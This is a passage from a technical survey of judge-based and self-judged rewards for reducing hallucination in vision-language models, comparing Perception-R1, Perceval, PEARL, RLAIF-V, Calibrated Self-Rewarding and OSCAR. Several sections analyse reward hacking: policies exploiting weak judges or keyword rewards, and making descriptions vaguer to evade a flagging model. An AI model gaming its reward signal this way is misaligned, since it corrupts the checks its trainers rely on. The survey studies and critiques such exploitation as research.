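The full method scores 2.4 points higher than the answer-only reward, but those two runs differ in more than the perception reward. Compared with the run that lacks only that reward, the full method scores 1.4 points higher, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks, all except EMMA. Supervised fine-tuning on Gemini's solutions to the same problems lowered the average to 44.1, below the untrained model, so the gain doesn't come simply from copying a stronger model's text.

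An outside test was less favorable to Perception-R1. Miao and colleagues evaluated the trained model on a partly different set of eight benchmarks, where it averaged 45.46, the same as their own answer-only GRPO model. The untrained model averaged 42.45. Their GRPO model had about 27 times as many training questions as Perception-R1, so the tie suggests that, on these tests, more questions with checkable answers can make up for the missing perception reward. It doesn't show that the perception reward is useless.

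When Xiao and colleagues replaced the 32B judge with smaller models of the same family, the results got steadily worse. With a 7B judge, the trained model scored below the untrained one on MathVerse (46.1% against 47.4%) and MathVision (24.2% against 25.1%). The perception reward meanwhile rose quickly and levelled off early, a typical sign of reward hacking.

Showing the judge the image did not solve this. In another run, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B received the image and the rollout, without a list of facts, and rated their consistency from 0 to 1. Its ratings levelled off near the maximum after about 100 steps, while the answer reward fell behind that of the standard method. The final average was 51.0, compared with 50.6 for the answer reward alone and 51.7 for the answer reward with the repetition term. The text-only judge, which checked a short list of facts, was harder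 to exploit than the judge that saw the image but gave one overall rating.

Xiao and colleagues also reversed some of the judge's verdicts at random. The average fell to 51.9 with 10% reversed and 51.5 with 20%. They call the method robust because both figures exceed the 50.6 of answer-only training. But training with the repetition term and no perception reward reached 51.7, so reversing 10% of the verdicts removed most of the perception reward's benefit, and reversing 20% removed all of it. These are single runs, and differences of a few tenths could be chance.

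### Perceval: lowering the advantage of the false claim

Perception-R1 still gives each rollout one score, so when rollout C loses reward for misreading the bars, its correct subtraction also becomes less likely. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, address this with Perceval, a process reward model. Such a model judges the steps of a response as well as, or instead of, its final answer. Perceval receives the image, the question and the response. It checks each claim in the response against the image, then either declares the response correct or returns exact quotations of the false claims. A program finds those quotations in the response and marks their tokens.

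The marked tokens receive a lower advantage than the others:

token advantage = A − α · m · |A|

Here A is the GRPO advantage of the whole rollout, m is 1 for flagged tokens and 0 for all others, and α is 0.1. The table shows both methods applied to the chart example, assuming that Perceval flags every misreading and nothing else.

| Rollout | Answer only | Perception-R1 | Perceval, flagged tokens | Perceval, other tokens |
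|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: both bars right, answer right | +0.82 | +1.15 | none | +0.82 |
| C: both bars wrong, answer right | +0.82 | −0.26 | +0.73 | +0.82 |
| D: one bar wrong, answer wrong | −1.22 | −1.37 | −1.35 | −1.22 |
| E: both bars right, answer wrong | −1.22 | −0.66 | none | −1.22 |

Perceval's correction is more precise but much weaker. The misreadings in C keep a positive advantage, so the update still makes them more likely, only 10% less strongly than the correct readings in A and B. Over many updates, this difference can favor correct readings. The correct readings in E get no credit, because Perceval only lowers advantages. When all the rollouts in a group earn the same score, their advantages are zero, so Perceval's penalty is zero too, but Perception-R1 can still learn from such a group.

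Too strong a penalty lowered accuracy. On V*, a test of finding small objects in detailed images, the 3B model scored 80.1% without the penalty, 83.2% with α at 0.1 and 78.5% with α at 0.3. Min and colleagues suggest that the flagged quotations contain many harmless words, such as articles and prepositions, which a large penalty also suppresses.

### Perceval's training data and results

To train Perceval, Min and colleagues took images and questions mostly from visual search datasets, which ask about specific objects in large images, with a small share from mathematics and general tasks. They sampled three responses per question from the models they were going to train, and had a strong model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, mark the false visual claims in them. They then trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL to reproduce these annotations. According to the supplementary material,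 Perceval uses the same prompt as the annotating model.

The main paper gives neither the number of training examples nor the share of Perceval's flags that are correct. The second figure matters most for a judge, because a wrong flag penalizes a correct reading. Some indirect evidence comes from Min and colleagues' use of Perceval after training, to cut a response off just before the first flagged claim and let the model continue from there. With up to 16 rounds of this, the 3B model reached 89.5% on V*, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote over 16 responses. Cutting responses at random places would probably not have helped much, so the flags must contain real information about errors. On BLINK, which covers a wider range of visual skills, the advantage over voting was only about one point (49.5% to 48.4%), so Perceval may be much better at the kind of question it was trained on.

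In reinforcement learning, the team applied the penalty only to perception questions and used plain GRPO for the rest.

| Benchmark | 3B, GRPO | 3B, with Perceval | 7B, GRPO | 7B, with Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (visual search) | 80.1 | 83.2 | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| BLINK (basic visual skills) | 49.1 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| MathVision (competition problems) | 23.4 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 30.9 |
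| ChartQA (charts) | 83.3 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 84.4 |

Across the paper's eight benchmarks, the average gain over GRPO was 1.7 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger, and each model improved on seven of the eight. The differences on individual benchmarks are uncertain. V*, for example, has only 191 images, so the 3B model's gain there amounts to six questions. The penalty was not applied to the mathematics data, so the gains on MathVision suggest that better perception carried over to mathematics.

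Most of the gain on V* came from the answer reward. The 3B model scored 60.7% before this training. GRPO with only the answer reward added 19 points, and Perceval added another 3. In visual search, as in naming flower species, a reward for the answer already trains perception. Perceval should matter more on questions that need a long chain of reasoning between reading the image and answering, but Min and colleagues did not use it on those questions.

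### Does a steady rate of flags rule out exploitation?

Min and colleagues tested for reward hacking by tracking the share of rollouts in which Perceval flags at least one claim. The share fell early in training and then levelled off. They argue that a policy learning to deceive Perceval would keep driving the share down, and that the plateau therefore confirms that training avoided significant reward hacking.

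The plateau can't confirm this. Suppose the policy learns that Perceval rarely flags vague statements about position, and switches to them. The share of flagged rollouts would fall during the switch and then level off, producing the same curve. A policy whose perception kept improving would produce a continuous fall, which would be a warning sign under this argument. The curve also leaves out any false claims that Perceval misses, because it is based only on Perceval's flags.

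A convincing test would have people or an unrelated model, rather than Perceval, mark the false claims in rollouts from early and late in training. If Perceval missed a larger share of them in the later rollouts, the policy would be exploiting it. The paper reports no such check, so only Perceval's output indicates that the written claims became more accurate.

The benchmark scores provide some independent evidence, because Perceval had no part in the reference answers behind them. Severe reward hacking would probably have lowered the scores, as it did for Perception-R1 with the 7B judge. The small penalty also limits how much a policy could gain by evading the flags. Severe reward hacking therefore seems unlikely, but a mild form, in which descriptions become vaguer or errors harder to detect, remains possible. Xiao and colleagues used a better diagnostic. For the run whose judge saw the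 image, they plotted the judge's reward next to the answer reward, which comes from known answers. The judge's reward rose sharply while the answer reward fell behind that of the standard method.

### A checklist written in advance

A strong model can also do all of its work before training, leaving the checking to a rule. This is the approach of PEARL, which Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) present in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*. For each training question, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simpler questions about the image with short answers, such as the height of each bar. The policy answers the checklist five times in a separate prompt, and a rule scores the answers. These scores train perception directly, through their own GRPO term with a weight of 0.1. They also control how much the policy learns from the main question:

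scaled advantage = advantage × min(average checklist score, 0.5)

If the average is zero, PEARL skips the main question for that step. The paper describes this as halting the update when the model fails the perception check, but the check is very easy to pass, since one right answer anywhere in the five attempts is enough. The scaling stays constant once the average exceeds 0.5.

The scaling factor also depends only on the image and the checklist, so it is the same for every rollout of the main question. If the policy usually reads the bars correctly, PEARL multiplies the advantages of A, B and C by 0.5, and the lucky misreading in C still gets the same positive advantage as the correct readings. PEARL reduces learning from images that the policy generally can't read, but it doesn't detect a misreading in a particular rollout, so perceptual accuracy has to improve through the checklist training.

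That training seems to matter most. On six reasoning benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 44.2 with GRPO and 47.9 with the full method. With the weight of the checklist term set to zero, the average was only 44.8. On MathVerse, the score rose from 46.4 with GRPO to 50.8 with the full method, a gain of 4.4 points, although the abstract gives 6.6. Replacing GPT-4.1's checklist with a longer one based on a full description of the image lowered the average to 45.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that relevance to the task matters more than coverage.

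PEARL also helped a stronger model. GRPO lowered the average of Qwen3-VL-8B from 62.0 to 61.1, while PEARL raised it to 63.5.

### Similarity scores and keywords

*Perception Before Reasoning* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) trains perception and reasoning in two stages. The first stage uses about 36,000 questions that the policy already answered correctly in all eight attempts. An answer reward would teach the policy almost nothing on these questions, so the reward scores the description it writes before reasoning. One part of the reward is the description's similarity to the image, as measured by the frozen encoder FG-CLIP. Another is the share of listed keywords that appear in the description. The keywords come from a stronger model's descriptions (Seed1.5-VL), with some manual filtering. The second stage uses harder questions and only answer and format rewards.

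On MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 69.8% after initial supervised fine-tuning, 71.4% after the perception stage, and 76.0% after both the perception and reasoning stages. The reasoning stage alone gave 74.3%, so adding the perception stage raised the score by 1.7 points. Training perception and reasoning together gave 72.7%, which seems to contradict Perception-R1, where a combined reward worked well. But the rewards and data differ, and the comparison covers only one benchmark, so the results don't show whether separate stages are better in general.

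Neither part of the perception reward checks whether a sentence is true. "The dog is left of the boy" and "the boy is left of the dog" contain the same keywords, and similarity scores of this kind are often insensitive to such differences. Longer descriptions also have more chances to include a keyword, and the policy started to write excessively long ones, sometimes in loops. Without a length penalty, the average output was 35% longer and the MathVista score after the first stage was 69.1%, slightly lower than before the stage began. The penalty reduced the excess length, but keyword checks can still be exploited, as a controlled study of reward hacking discussed later also found.

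### The price of a judge and the errors it passes on

Judging every rollout takes a lot of compute. Training Perception-R1 took about 16 hours on 16 GPUs, eight of which ran only the judge. Judging took 47.5 of the 154.3 seconds in an average step, making the step 44.5% longer than with GRPO alone. Xiao and colleagues put the total at 167 GPU-hours, but this excludes the judge GPUs' idle time. Reserving all 16 GPUs for the whole run would take about 256 GPU-hours.

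Smaller judges cost less to run. Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* that small process reward models can match larger ones at detecting errors. But finding errors in a fixed set of responses is easier than judging a policy that learns from every verdict, and the 7B judge in Perception-R1 failed at the harder task. PEARL avoids this problem by paying for GPT-4.1 once and then using a rule. It needed less training time than DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a perception reward, partly because it skips questions that the policy can't read.

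All four methods also inherit errors from the stronger model they rely on. Xiao and colleagues inspected 100 of their fact lists and found minor perception errors in four of them. If a list has four facts and one is wrong, a rollout that describes the diagram correctly gets a perception reward of 0.75, while one that repeats the error gets 1. Keeping only solutions with right answers doesn't remove these errors, because Gemini, like the policy, can misread a diagram and still reach the right answer.

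These errors could be more harmful than the random reversals in the robustness test. Random errors partly cancel out over many rollouts, but a model that regularly misjudges a certain kind of angle or undercounts crowded objects pushes the policy in the same direction every time. Perceval could have the same problem in a less visible form. It learned which claims to flag from Gemini's annotations, so if Gemini accepts a wrong count, Perceval probably will too.

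The filtering also removes the images on which a perception reward would be most useful. Perception-R1 dropped nearly a third of its problems (659 of 2,101), mainly ones that Gemini, the stronger model, did not solve. It therefore has no facts to check for those problems.

The contents of the lists also depend on the dataset. For Geometry3K, 82% of the facts in a sample could only have come from the image. For GeoQA+, another set of geometry problems, the share was 25%, and the rest followed from the question's text or from reasoning. A policy trained on the GeoQA+ lists could earn most of its perception reward without looking at the diagram.

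Even accurate descriptions from a stronger model can be bad for the policy to learn from, because they mention details that the policy can't see. Work on OSCAR, a method in which a model checks its own sentences, found that a stronger teacher's captions can increase hallucination.

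## RLAIF-V and Calibrated Self-Rewarding: preference pairs scored by models

One way to avoid the problem with a stronger model's descriptions is to have the policy write the training responses itself and use a judge only to choose the better one. Researchers began using such preferences to train VLMs against hallucination in 2023, with people as the first judges. Other models soon replaced them, and by 2024 some policies were ranking their own responses. The VLMs in these experiments are long outdated, so their hallucination rates are no guide to current models, but the methods remain more relevant. For example, OSCAR, the method in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), still relies on yes/no questions.

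### Human comparisons and corrections

For *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues collected 10,000 human comparisons at a cost of $3,000. Crowdworkers looked at an image and two responses and picked the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. The team trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores to train LLaVA-RLHF with reinforcement learning.

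The reward model started as a VLM of the same kind as the policy, and it sometimes missed the policy's hallucinations. The policy learned to raise its score by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model extra text about each image, such as five captions written by people. If no caption mentions a frisbee, the reward model can more easily detect that a frisbee in the response is invented. On MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test graded by GPT-4, the 7B policy scored 1.8 before reinforcement learning, 1.8 after training with the plain reward model, and 2.1 with the caption-aided one. The caption-aided version also penalised long answers, so the captions may not account for all of the improvement.

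In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct responses instead of comparing them. Annotators rewrote only the false segments, an average of 2.65 per response, so the original and corrected responses in each pair differ only where the model made an error. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. The team trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that gives extra weight to the corrected segments.

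With only 1,400 corrected responses, Yu, Yao and colleagues reduced the share of responses with a hallucinated object from 33.6% to 21.9% in a human evaluation. The share with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, compared with 72.6% for LLaVA-RLHF, which used 10,000 comparisons. The two projects started from different models, and Yu, Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned theirs on questions with human answers, which reduced hallucination by itself. Corrections may therefore be less efficient relative to comparisons than these figures suggest.

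### RLAIF-V: counting rejected claims

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2024) replaces the human annotators with a model. The policy first answers the same prompt several times with different random seeds, so that the responses share a style and differ mainly in content. A text-only language model splits each response into single claims, leaves out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes/no question. A second VLM, the labeller, receives the image and answers each question separately. A claim counts as rejected if the labeller gives "no" a higher probability than "yes".

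score = −(number of rejected claims)

Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog running across a lawn, and one response adds that the dog is chasing a frisbee. The questions might be whether the dog is brown, whether it is running on a lawn, whether there is a frisbee, and whether the dog is chasing it. A good labeller answers no to the last two, so the response scores −2. A response that mentions only the brown dog and the lawn scores 0, so it becomes the preferred response in a pair with the first.

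"An animal is outdoors" would also score 0. As with CHAIR, a false claim lowers the score but an omission doesn't. To keep the policy from learning to be brief, the team dropped pairs with very short preferred responses until the average lengths of preferred and rejected responses differed by less than a word. This controls for length but not vagueness. Dividing the rejections by the number of claims worked worse, perhaps because a response can then offset a false claim with many safe ones.

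The method also can't correct an error that appears in every response. If all of them mention the frisbee, they all lose the same points, and no pair contrasts a response that has the error with one that doesn't.

Splitting the responses was essential. Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on preference pairs from different labelling methods and tested it on Object HalBench, which measures the share of detailed descriptions that contain an invented object. Before this training, the model's rate was 54.5%.

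| Labels | Pairs that people agreed with | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| One overall score per response | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| OmniLMM 12B, a smaller labeller | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V, from an existing dataset | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Training with one overall score per response achieved almost nothing. The agreement figures are rough, since a pair counted as correct even if the evaluators considered both responses equally good. The three figures for the team's own labels are also all multiples of 1/30, which suggests a small sample. Still, the difference between 66.7% and 96.7% is large, and the hallucination rates support the same conclusion.

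Using the prompts from *RLHF-V*, LLaVA 1.5 7B reached a rate of 10.1% with model-scored pairs and 28.5% with the original human-corrected ones. The advantage seems to come from training on the policy's own responses, and it doesn't show that a model judges images better than a person. LLaVA 1.5 7B hadn't written any of the responses that people corrected, and replacing only the preferred responses in the model-scored pairs with the human-corrected ones raised the rate to 25.7%, nearly as bad as with the original human-corrected pairs.

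### A model as its own labeller

In the main experiments, one policy learned from a larger model's labels and another learned from labels it generated itself. Both trained for four rounds, with new responses and labels in each. The human evaluation covers 146 prompts.

| Test | LLaVA 1.5 7B, before | After, labels from LLaVA-NeXT 34B | OmniLMM 12B, before | After, its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
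| Descriptions with an invented object | 54.5% | 10.5% | 19.4% | 4.5% |
| Responses with any hallucination, marked by people | 67.1% | 44.5% | 52.7% | 35.6% |
| Accuracy on yes/no questions (AMBER) | 73.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% | 88.0% |
| General ability (MMStar) | 33.3 | 35.4 | 39.7 | 40.9 |

In the human evaluation, both policies reduced hallucination by about a third. No other model judged the images for OmniLMM, although a small Llama 3 model, which only processed text, split the responses and wrote the questions. This is evidence that self-judgement works, because human evaluators confirmed the improvement and the model's general ability didn't suffer.

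OmniLMM's improvement also supports the earlier suggestion that checking a claim is easier than producing one. The other run supports it too, since the trained LLaVA 1.5 7B hallucinated less than its labeller, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, whose hallucination rate was 53.4% in the human evaluation. A model writing a long description has many opportunities to add something that usually belongs in such a scene, while a single question directs it to one detail.

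The two runs started from different policies, so they don't show that a model's own labels are as good as a stronger model's. Yu, Zhang and colleagues did not train OmniLMM on labels from a stronger model. The closest comparison is in the earlier table, where a better labeller clearly helped. LLaVA 1.5 7B ended with a rate of 20.6% when the 34B model supplied the labels and 33.0% when OmniLMM did.

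The pairs OmniLMM labeled in its first round also reduced hallucination in four other VLMs, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself, which suggests that the labels did not mostly reflect OmniLMM's quirks. People still found hallucinations in more than a third of OmniLMM's responses after training. It invented objects in only 4.5% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, but that benchmark, like CHAIR, covers only common objects.

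### Calibrated Self-Rewarding, step by step

*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) scores the policy's sentences without asking it questions about its claims. It combines the probability that the policy gives its own sentences with an image–text similarity score like the one Chen and colleagues used. The frozen encoder here is CLIP, which turns images and sentences into vectors that point in similar directions when the image and sentence match. The similarity score is based on the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

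1. The policy writes several candidates for the next sentence of its response.
2. Each candidate receives the policy's own score, R_T, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
3. It also receives an image score, R_I, from CLIP.
4. A weighted sum combines the two scores.
5. The search keeps the candidates with the highest and lowest sums, and the policy continues from them until the responses are complete.
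6. The response with the highest total becomes the preferred one in a pair, and the one with the lowest total becomes the other.
7. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO. The updated policy then starts the next round with the same 13,000 or so images and prompts.

For a sentence s, the formulas are:

R_I(s) = max(100 · cos(image, s), 0)

R(s) = λ · R_I(s) + (1 − λ) · R_T(s), with λ = 0.9

Zhou and colleagues can't have used exactly these formulas. The cosine between an image and a fitting caption is often around 0.3, which would make the image term about 27. The policy's own term could never exceed 0.1 and would hardly ever affect the ranking. But they report average rewards of about 0.5, so they probably scaled the terms differently. The example below leaves out the factor of 100.

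Suppose a photograph shows two dogs on a lawn and no frisbee. Dogs and frisbees often appear together in the policy's training text, so the policy gives a false sentence mentioning a frisbee a higher probability than an accurate one.

| Candidate sentence | Policy's own score | CLIP similarity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog leaps to catch a frisbee." | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.263 |
| "Two dogs stand on a lawn." | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.282 |

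The policy's own score is higher for the false sentence about the frisbee. Adding the image score with weight λ = 0.9 reverses the ranking, because 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.12 is greater than 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.20. With equal weights, the false sentence would still rank higher, by 0.235 to 0.210. The true sentence ranks higher only when λ is above about 0.73.

### Gains over five rounds

Zhou and colleagues trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The averages below use their method, which puts twelve benchmark scores on a 100-point scale and subtracts the CHAIR scores from 100 so that higher is better.

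| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, average | 66.6 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| 7B, CHAIR-S | 48.8 | 26.6 | 23.0 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 18.3 |
| 13B, average | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 71.7 |
| 13B, CHAIR-S | 48.3 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.0 |

The first round produced about three quarters of the total gain in the 7B model's average. The 13B model's average peaked in the third round and then fell by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. More than half of the rise in both averages by round three came from the two CHAIR scores. The 7B model gained only 1.1 points on POPE over the same three rounds. With a different VLM, Vila 7B, CHAIR-S fell only from 31.0 to 28.0.

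CHAIR fell for the 13B model even though its captions grew from 90 to 108 words over three rounds, so shorter captions can't explain the drop. As printed, the reward adds up positive scores for every sentence, which would favour longer responses. Vaguer captions might explain part of the drop. In one of the paper's examples, the 13B model before this training counts eleven people around a red tram. After the first and second rounds it mentions at least nine, and after the third only "several passengers". One caption is weak evidence, but CHAIR would not detect such a change, and Zhou and colleagues don't report recall.

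The rewards of the training pairs levelled off too. In pairs from the untrained 7B model, the preferred response scored 0.033 higher on average than the rejected one. After one round of training the difference was 0.025, and it stayed near that level. Zhou and colleagues argue that pairs whose responses are harder to tell apart strengthen learning. That holds only if the higher-scoring response is more accurate, and small score differences are more likely to be noise.

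Later researchers tried to keep the pairs informative. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025), the policy creates the worse response by adding hallucinations to the better one, and a schedule changes how many it adds each round. This guarantees a known difference between the two responses, but the policy trains on errors it might not make on its own.

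Gains from repeated rounds also diminish outside vision. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used up to six rounds of DPO to train a model to describe another language model's internal states in words. The first few rounds brought large gains and the later ones smaller gains, while the outputs became more repetitive. There is therefore fairly good evidence that gains level off over repeated rounds, but only weak evidence that later rounds reverse the main gains. Later rounds can still damage qualities that the main score doesn't measure.

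### Self-judgement or the outside encoder?

Despite its name, Calibrated Self-Rewarding gives the outside encoder's score nine times the weight of the policy's own score. Zhou and colleagues tested what each score contributes by removing the other.

| Scores used to choose the pairs | 7B, average | 13B, average |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 66.6 | 68.1 |
| Policy's own score only | 68.5 | 68.1 |
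| CLIP score only | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | 72.4 | 72.0 |

Without the image score, the gain shrinks from 5.8 points to 1.9 for the smaller model and disappears for the larger one. The policy's own score is therefore a poor reward signal by itself, since a sentence's probability depends on how common it is as well as on the image, and hallucinations are often very common sentences. Raising the weight of the image score from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9 lowered the 7B model's CHAIR-S from 40.8 to 28.2 and then to 21.0.

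CLIP alone did hardly any better, which is harder to explain because a weight of 0.9 is already close to using CLIP alone. *L-CLIPScore* (2025), a study of captioning models trained on a similar image–text score, may explain it. Models trained on that score alone produced ungrammatical text that repeated visual keywords, because such text still matched the image well. Adding a reward for resembling human captions prevented this. In Calibrated Self-Rewarding, the policy's own score could similarly keep the sentences fluent while CLIP rewards them for matching the image. This is a guess, since *Calibrated Self-Rewarding* doesn't examine the text from the CLIP-only run.

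As a baseline, Zhou and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 which of two of its own responses was better, and trained it on its choices. By their averaging method, the 7B model scored 70.3 and the 13B model 69.4, both higher than in the runs that used only the policy's own probabilities. The 7B model's CHAIR-S fell to 24.0, not far from the 21.0 that the full method reached in three rounds. But its score on LLaVA-Bench, which grades open-ended answers, fell from 63.4 to 61.2, while the full method raised it to 71.1.

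This baseline also did much better than the overall scores in *RLAIF-V*, which barely reduced hallucination even with a 34B labeller. Choosing between two responses may be easier than grading each one, but the data and training also differed. The results support asking a model about its responses more than trusting its probabilities, and they support adding an outside encoder to either method.

The judge is also not fully independent of the policy. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP image encoder, and Zhou and colleagues chose a matching one for the judge. If the encoder loses a small detail when it converts the picture into vectors, neither the policy nor the judge can recover it. However, CLIP compares the picture with the sentence directly, without relying on a language model's learned associations, such as frisbees with dogs.

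Zhou and colleagues also prove that giving the image score some weight reduces the error of a policy that relies too heavily on text. The proof uses a simplified linear model and assumes that CLIP recovers the relevant information from the image, an assumption that is doubtful for many details.

### What CLIP misses

CLIP encodes a whole picture as one vector and a whole sentence as another, and the main objects strongly influence both. A wrong number may therefore change the similarity as little as swapped positions do. Suppose the policy in the dog example also writes "Three dogs stand on a lawn", with 0.18 as its own score and 0.295 as the CLIP similarity. The weighted sum is 0.284, higher than the true sentence's 0.282, so the method would train the policy to miscount.

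Differences this small are realistic. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared 22,000 captions with corrupted versions of them. The median similarity to the image fell only from 0.303 to 0.294, and the corruption lowered the similarity by 0.008 or more in just a quarter of the pairs. Part of the reason is that the version of CLIP it used reads only the first 77 tokens, and in 43% of the pairs the corruption came later. But even among the remaining pairs, fewer than half showed a drop that large. Calibrated Self-Rewarding avoids the length problem by scoring single sentences of at most 74 tokens, but not the low sensitivity. The 2026 test used a small CLIP model, and a larger one might do better.

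Pictures that require exact reading are the hardest case. In *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two VLMs transcribe drawings of graphs and Sudoku grids before solving them. They then measured how well several possible rewards correlated with whether the transcription was right. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

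| Reward | Graphs | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.00 | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| Final answer is right | 0.35 to 0.41 | 0.42 to 0.43 |
| Judgement by a stronger VLM | 0.96 | 0.72 to 0.75 |

On these tasks, CLIP was a worse guide to perception than an ordinary outcome reward. The test is about as unfavourable to CLIP as possible, because a transcription counted as right only if every line or digit was correct, and CLIP learned mostly from captioned web images. CLIP would certainly do better on photographs of everyday objects, but charts, diagrams and documents are more like the Sudoku grids than like such photographs.

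Robotics researchers who use CLIP to score a robot's progress from camera images have found similar limits. *MARVL* (2026) cites several studies in which the signal was fuzzy and produced false positives, and *Reward-Zero* (2026) found it noisier when the relevant objects were small or partly hidden. *Reward-Zero* still chose CLIP over a VLM that describes each camera image. CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per image and recognised progress correctly in 13 of 18 cases, while the VLM took 2 seconds and got 12 right.

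## OSCAR: a model checks its own sentences

In the Calibrated Self-Rewarding experiments, a policy's probabilities for its own sentences were a poor reward, and asking the policy about its responses worked better. OSCAR, the method from *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, also asks the policy questions. It relies on the fact that a model often answers a direct question about an object correctly after getting the same object wrong in a caption, which is the strongest argument for self-judged rewards. In the paper's example, LLaVA-1.5 describes a room and includes a wall clock that isn't there, but answers no when asked "Is there a clock in the image?"

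### Checking compared with writing

The OSCAR team measured this gap on 500 COCO photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote a caption for each, and the team then asked it about every object it had invented. They deleted the objects whose presence the model denied. This lowered CHAIR-S by 13 percentage points, from 49.0% to 36.0%, while CHAIR-I dropped from 14.3% to 9.3%. The second drop implies that the model denied about 39% of its invented objects. (If 143 of 1,000 mentioned objects are invented, deleting 55 of them leaves 88 of 945, or 9.3%.)

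The team asked only about invented objects, so a model that answered no to every question would have reduced both measures to zero. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which studies the same gap in text models, counts two kinds of checking error: accepting a false statement and rejecting a true one. The OSCAR measurement doesn't show how often the model would reject true statements.

Wang and Lai (2026) measured both in *CLOSE*. They asked four VLMs about the real and invented objects in the models' own captions, showing them the image but not the caption. The models denied only 1% to 9% of the real objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B denied 62% of its invented objects on COCO. *CLOSE* used different images, prompts and object-counting methods from OSCAR, which may explain why this figure is so much higher than 39%.

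About 26 of every 100 different objects mentioned in LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO captions were invented. At these rates, deleting every object the model denies would remove about 16 of the 26 invented objects and at most 7 of the 74 real ones. A general tendency to say no therefore doesn't explain why the model denies invented objects more often than real ones.

LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B still confirmed between 38% and 56% of the objects they had invented, often with probabilities as high as those for real objects, so a stricter cutoff would also reject many real ones. The check is least reliable near the end of a caption, where invented objects are most common. When the cutoff was set to reject 35% of all objects, the models wrongly rejected 5% to 18% of the real objects in the first fifth of the captions and 30% to 50% in the last fifth.

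According to OSCAR, the gap arises because plausible language patterns outweigh the image in a long description but have less influence on the answer to a specific question. Wang and Lai tested part of this explanation by adding the caption written so far to the question. The share of invented objects that the models confirmed rose by only 5.8 to 9.5 percentage points. The preceding text therefore seems to cause some of the errors, but most of the gap remains when the model sees that text.

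### Captions from a stronger model

The OSCAR team also argues against external supervision. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, which had a POPE F1 of 85.87%, on detailed descriptions that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote for up to 10,000 images. Qwen3-VL-8B has a POPE F1 of 88.91%, but every fine-tuned version of LLaVA scored below its starting score, and the score fell further as the team added more captions.

Hallucination in the student's own captions also got worse. The table shows results on AMBER, a benchmark with its own photographs and object labels, after training on 10,000 captions from different sources.

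| Source of the training captions | Mentioned objects that are invented | Captions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.2% | 62.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself, unselected | 7.5% | 30.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B itself, selected by OSCAR | 4.5% | 15.4% |

The team attributes the harm to a mismatch between the captions and what the student can perceive. The teacher mentions details the student can't make out, such as a computer mouse or a floor lamp. The student learns that captions contain such details and adds plausible ones, like a mirror above the fireplace. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (2024) had already proposed this explanation and simplified training captions to match what each model could perceive.

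Caption length could also explain much of the result. In Wang and Lai's tests on AMBER, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 296 tokens per caption and LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote 97. The two models invented almost the same share of the objects they mentioned (7.6% and 7.7%), but 60.1% of Qwen's captions contained a hallucination, compared with 36.0% of LLaVA's. After fine-tuning, the student's rate was 62.7%, close to its teacher's. The student may have learned to write long captions, which give it more chances to make a mistake.

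Length may also have contributed to the smaller rise in the share of invented objects, from 7.6% to 9.2%. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR score rises as the model is allowed to write longer responses. The teacher's errors are another possible cause, since the student learned to imitate them too.

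Length can't directly explain the drop on POPE, where the answers are yes or no. But training only on long captions might make a model's short answers less accurate, no matter who wrote the captions. A POPE score for the student trained on its own captions would help settle this, but the team reports only AMBER results for that model.

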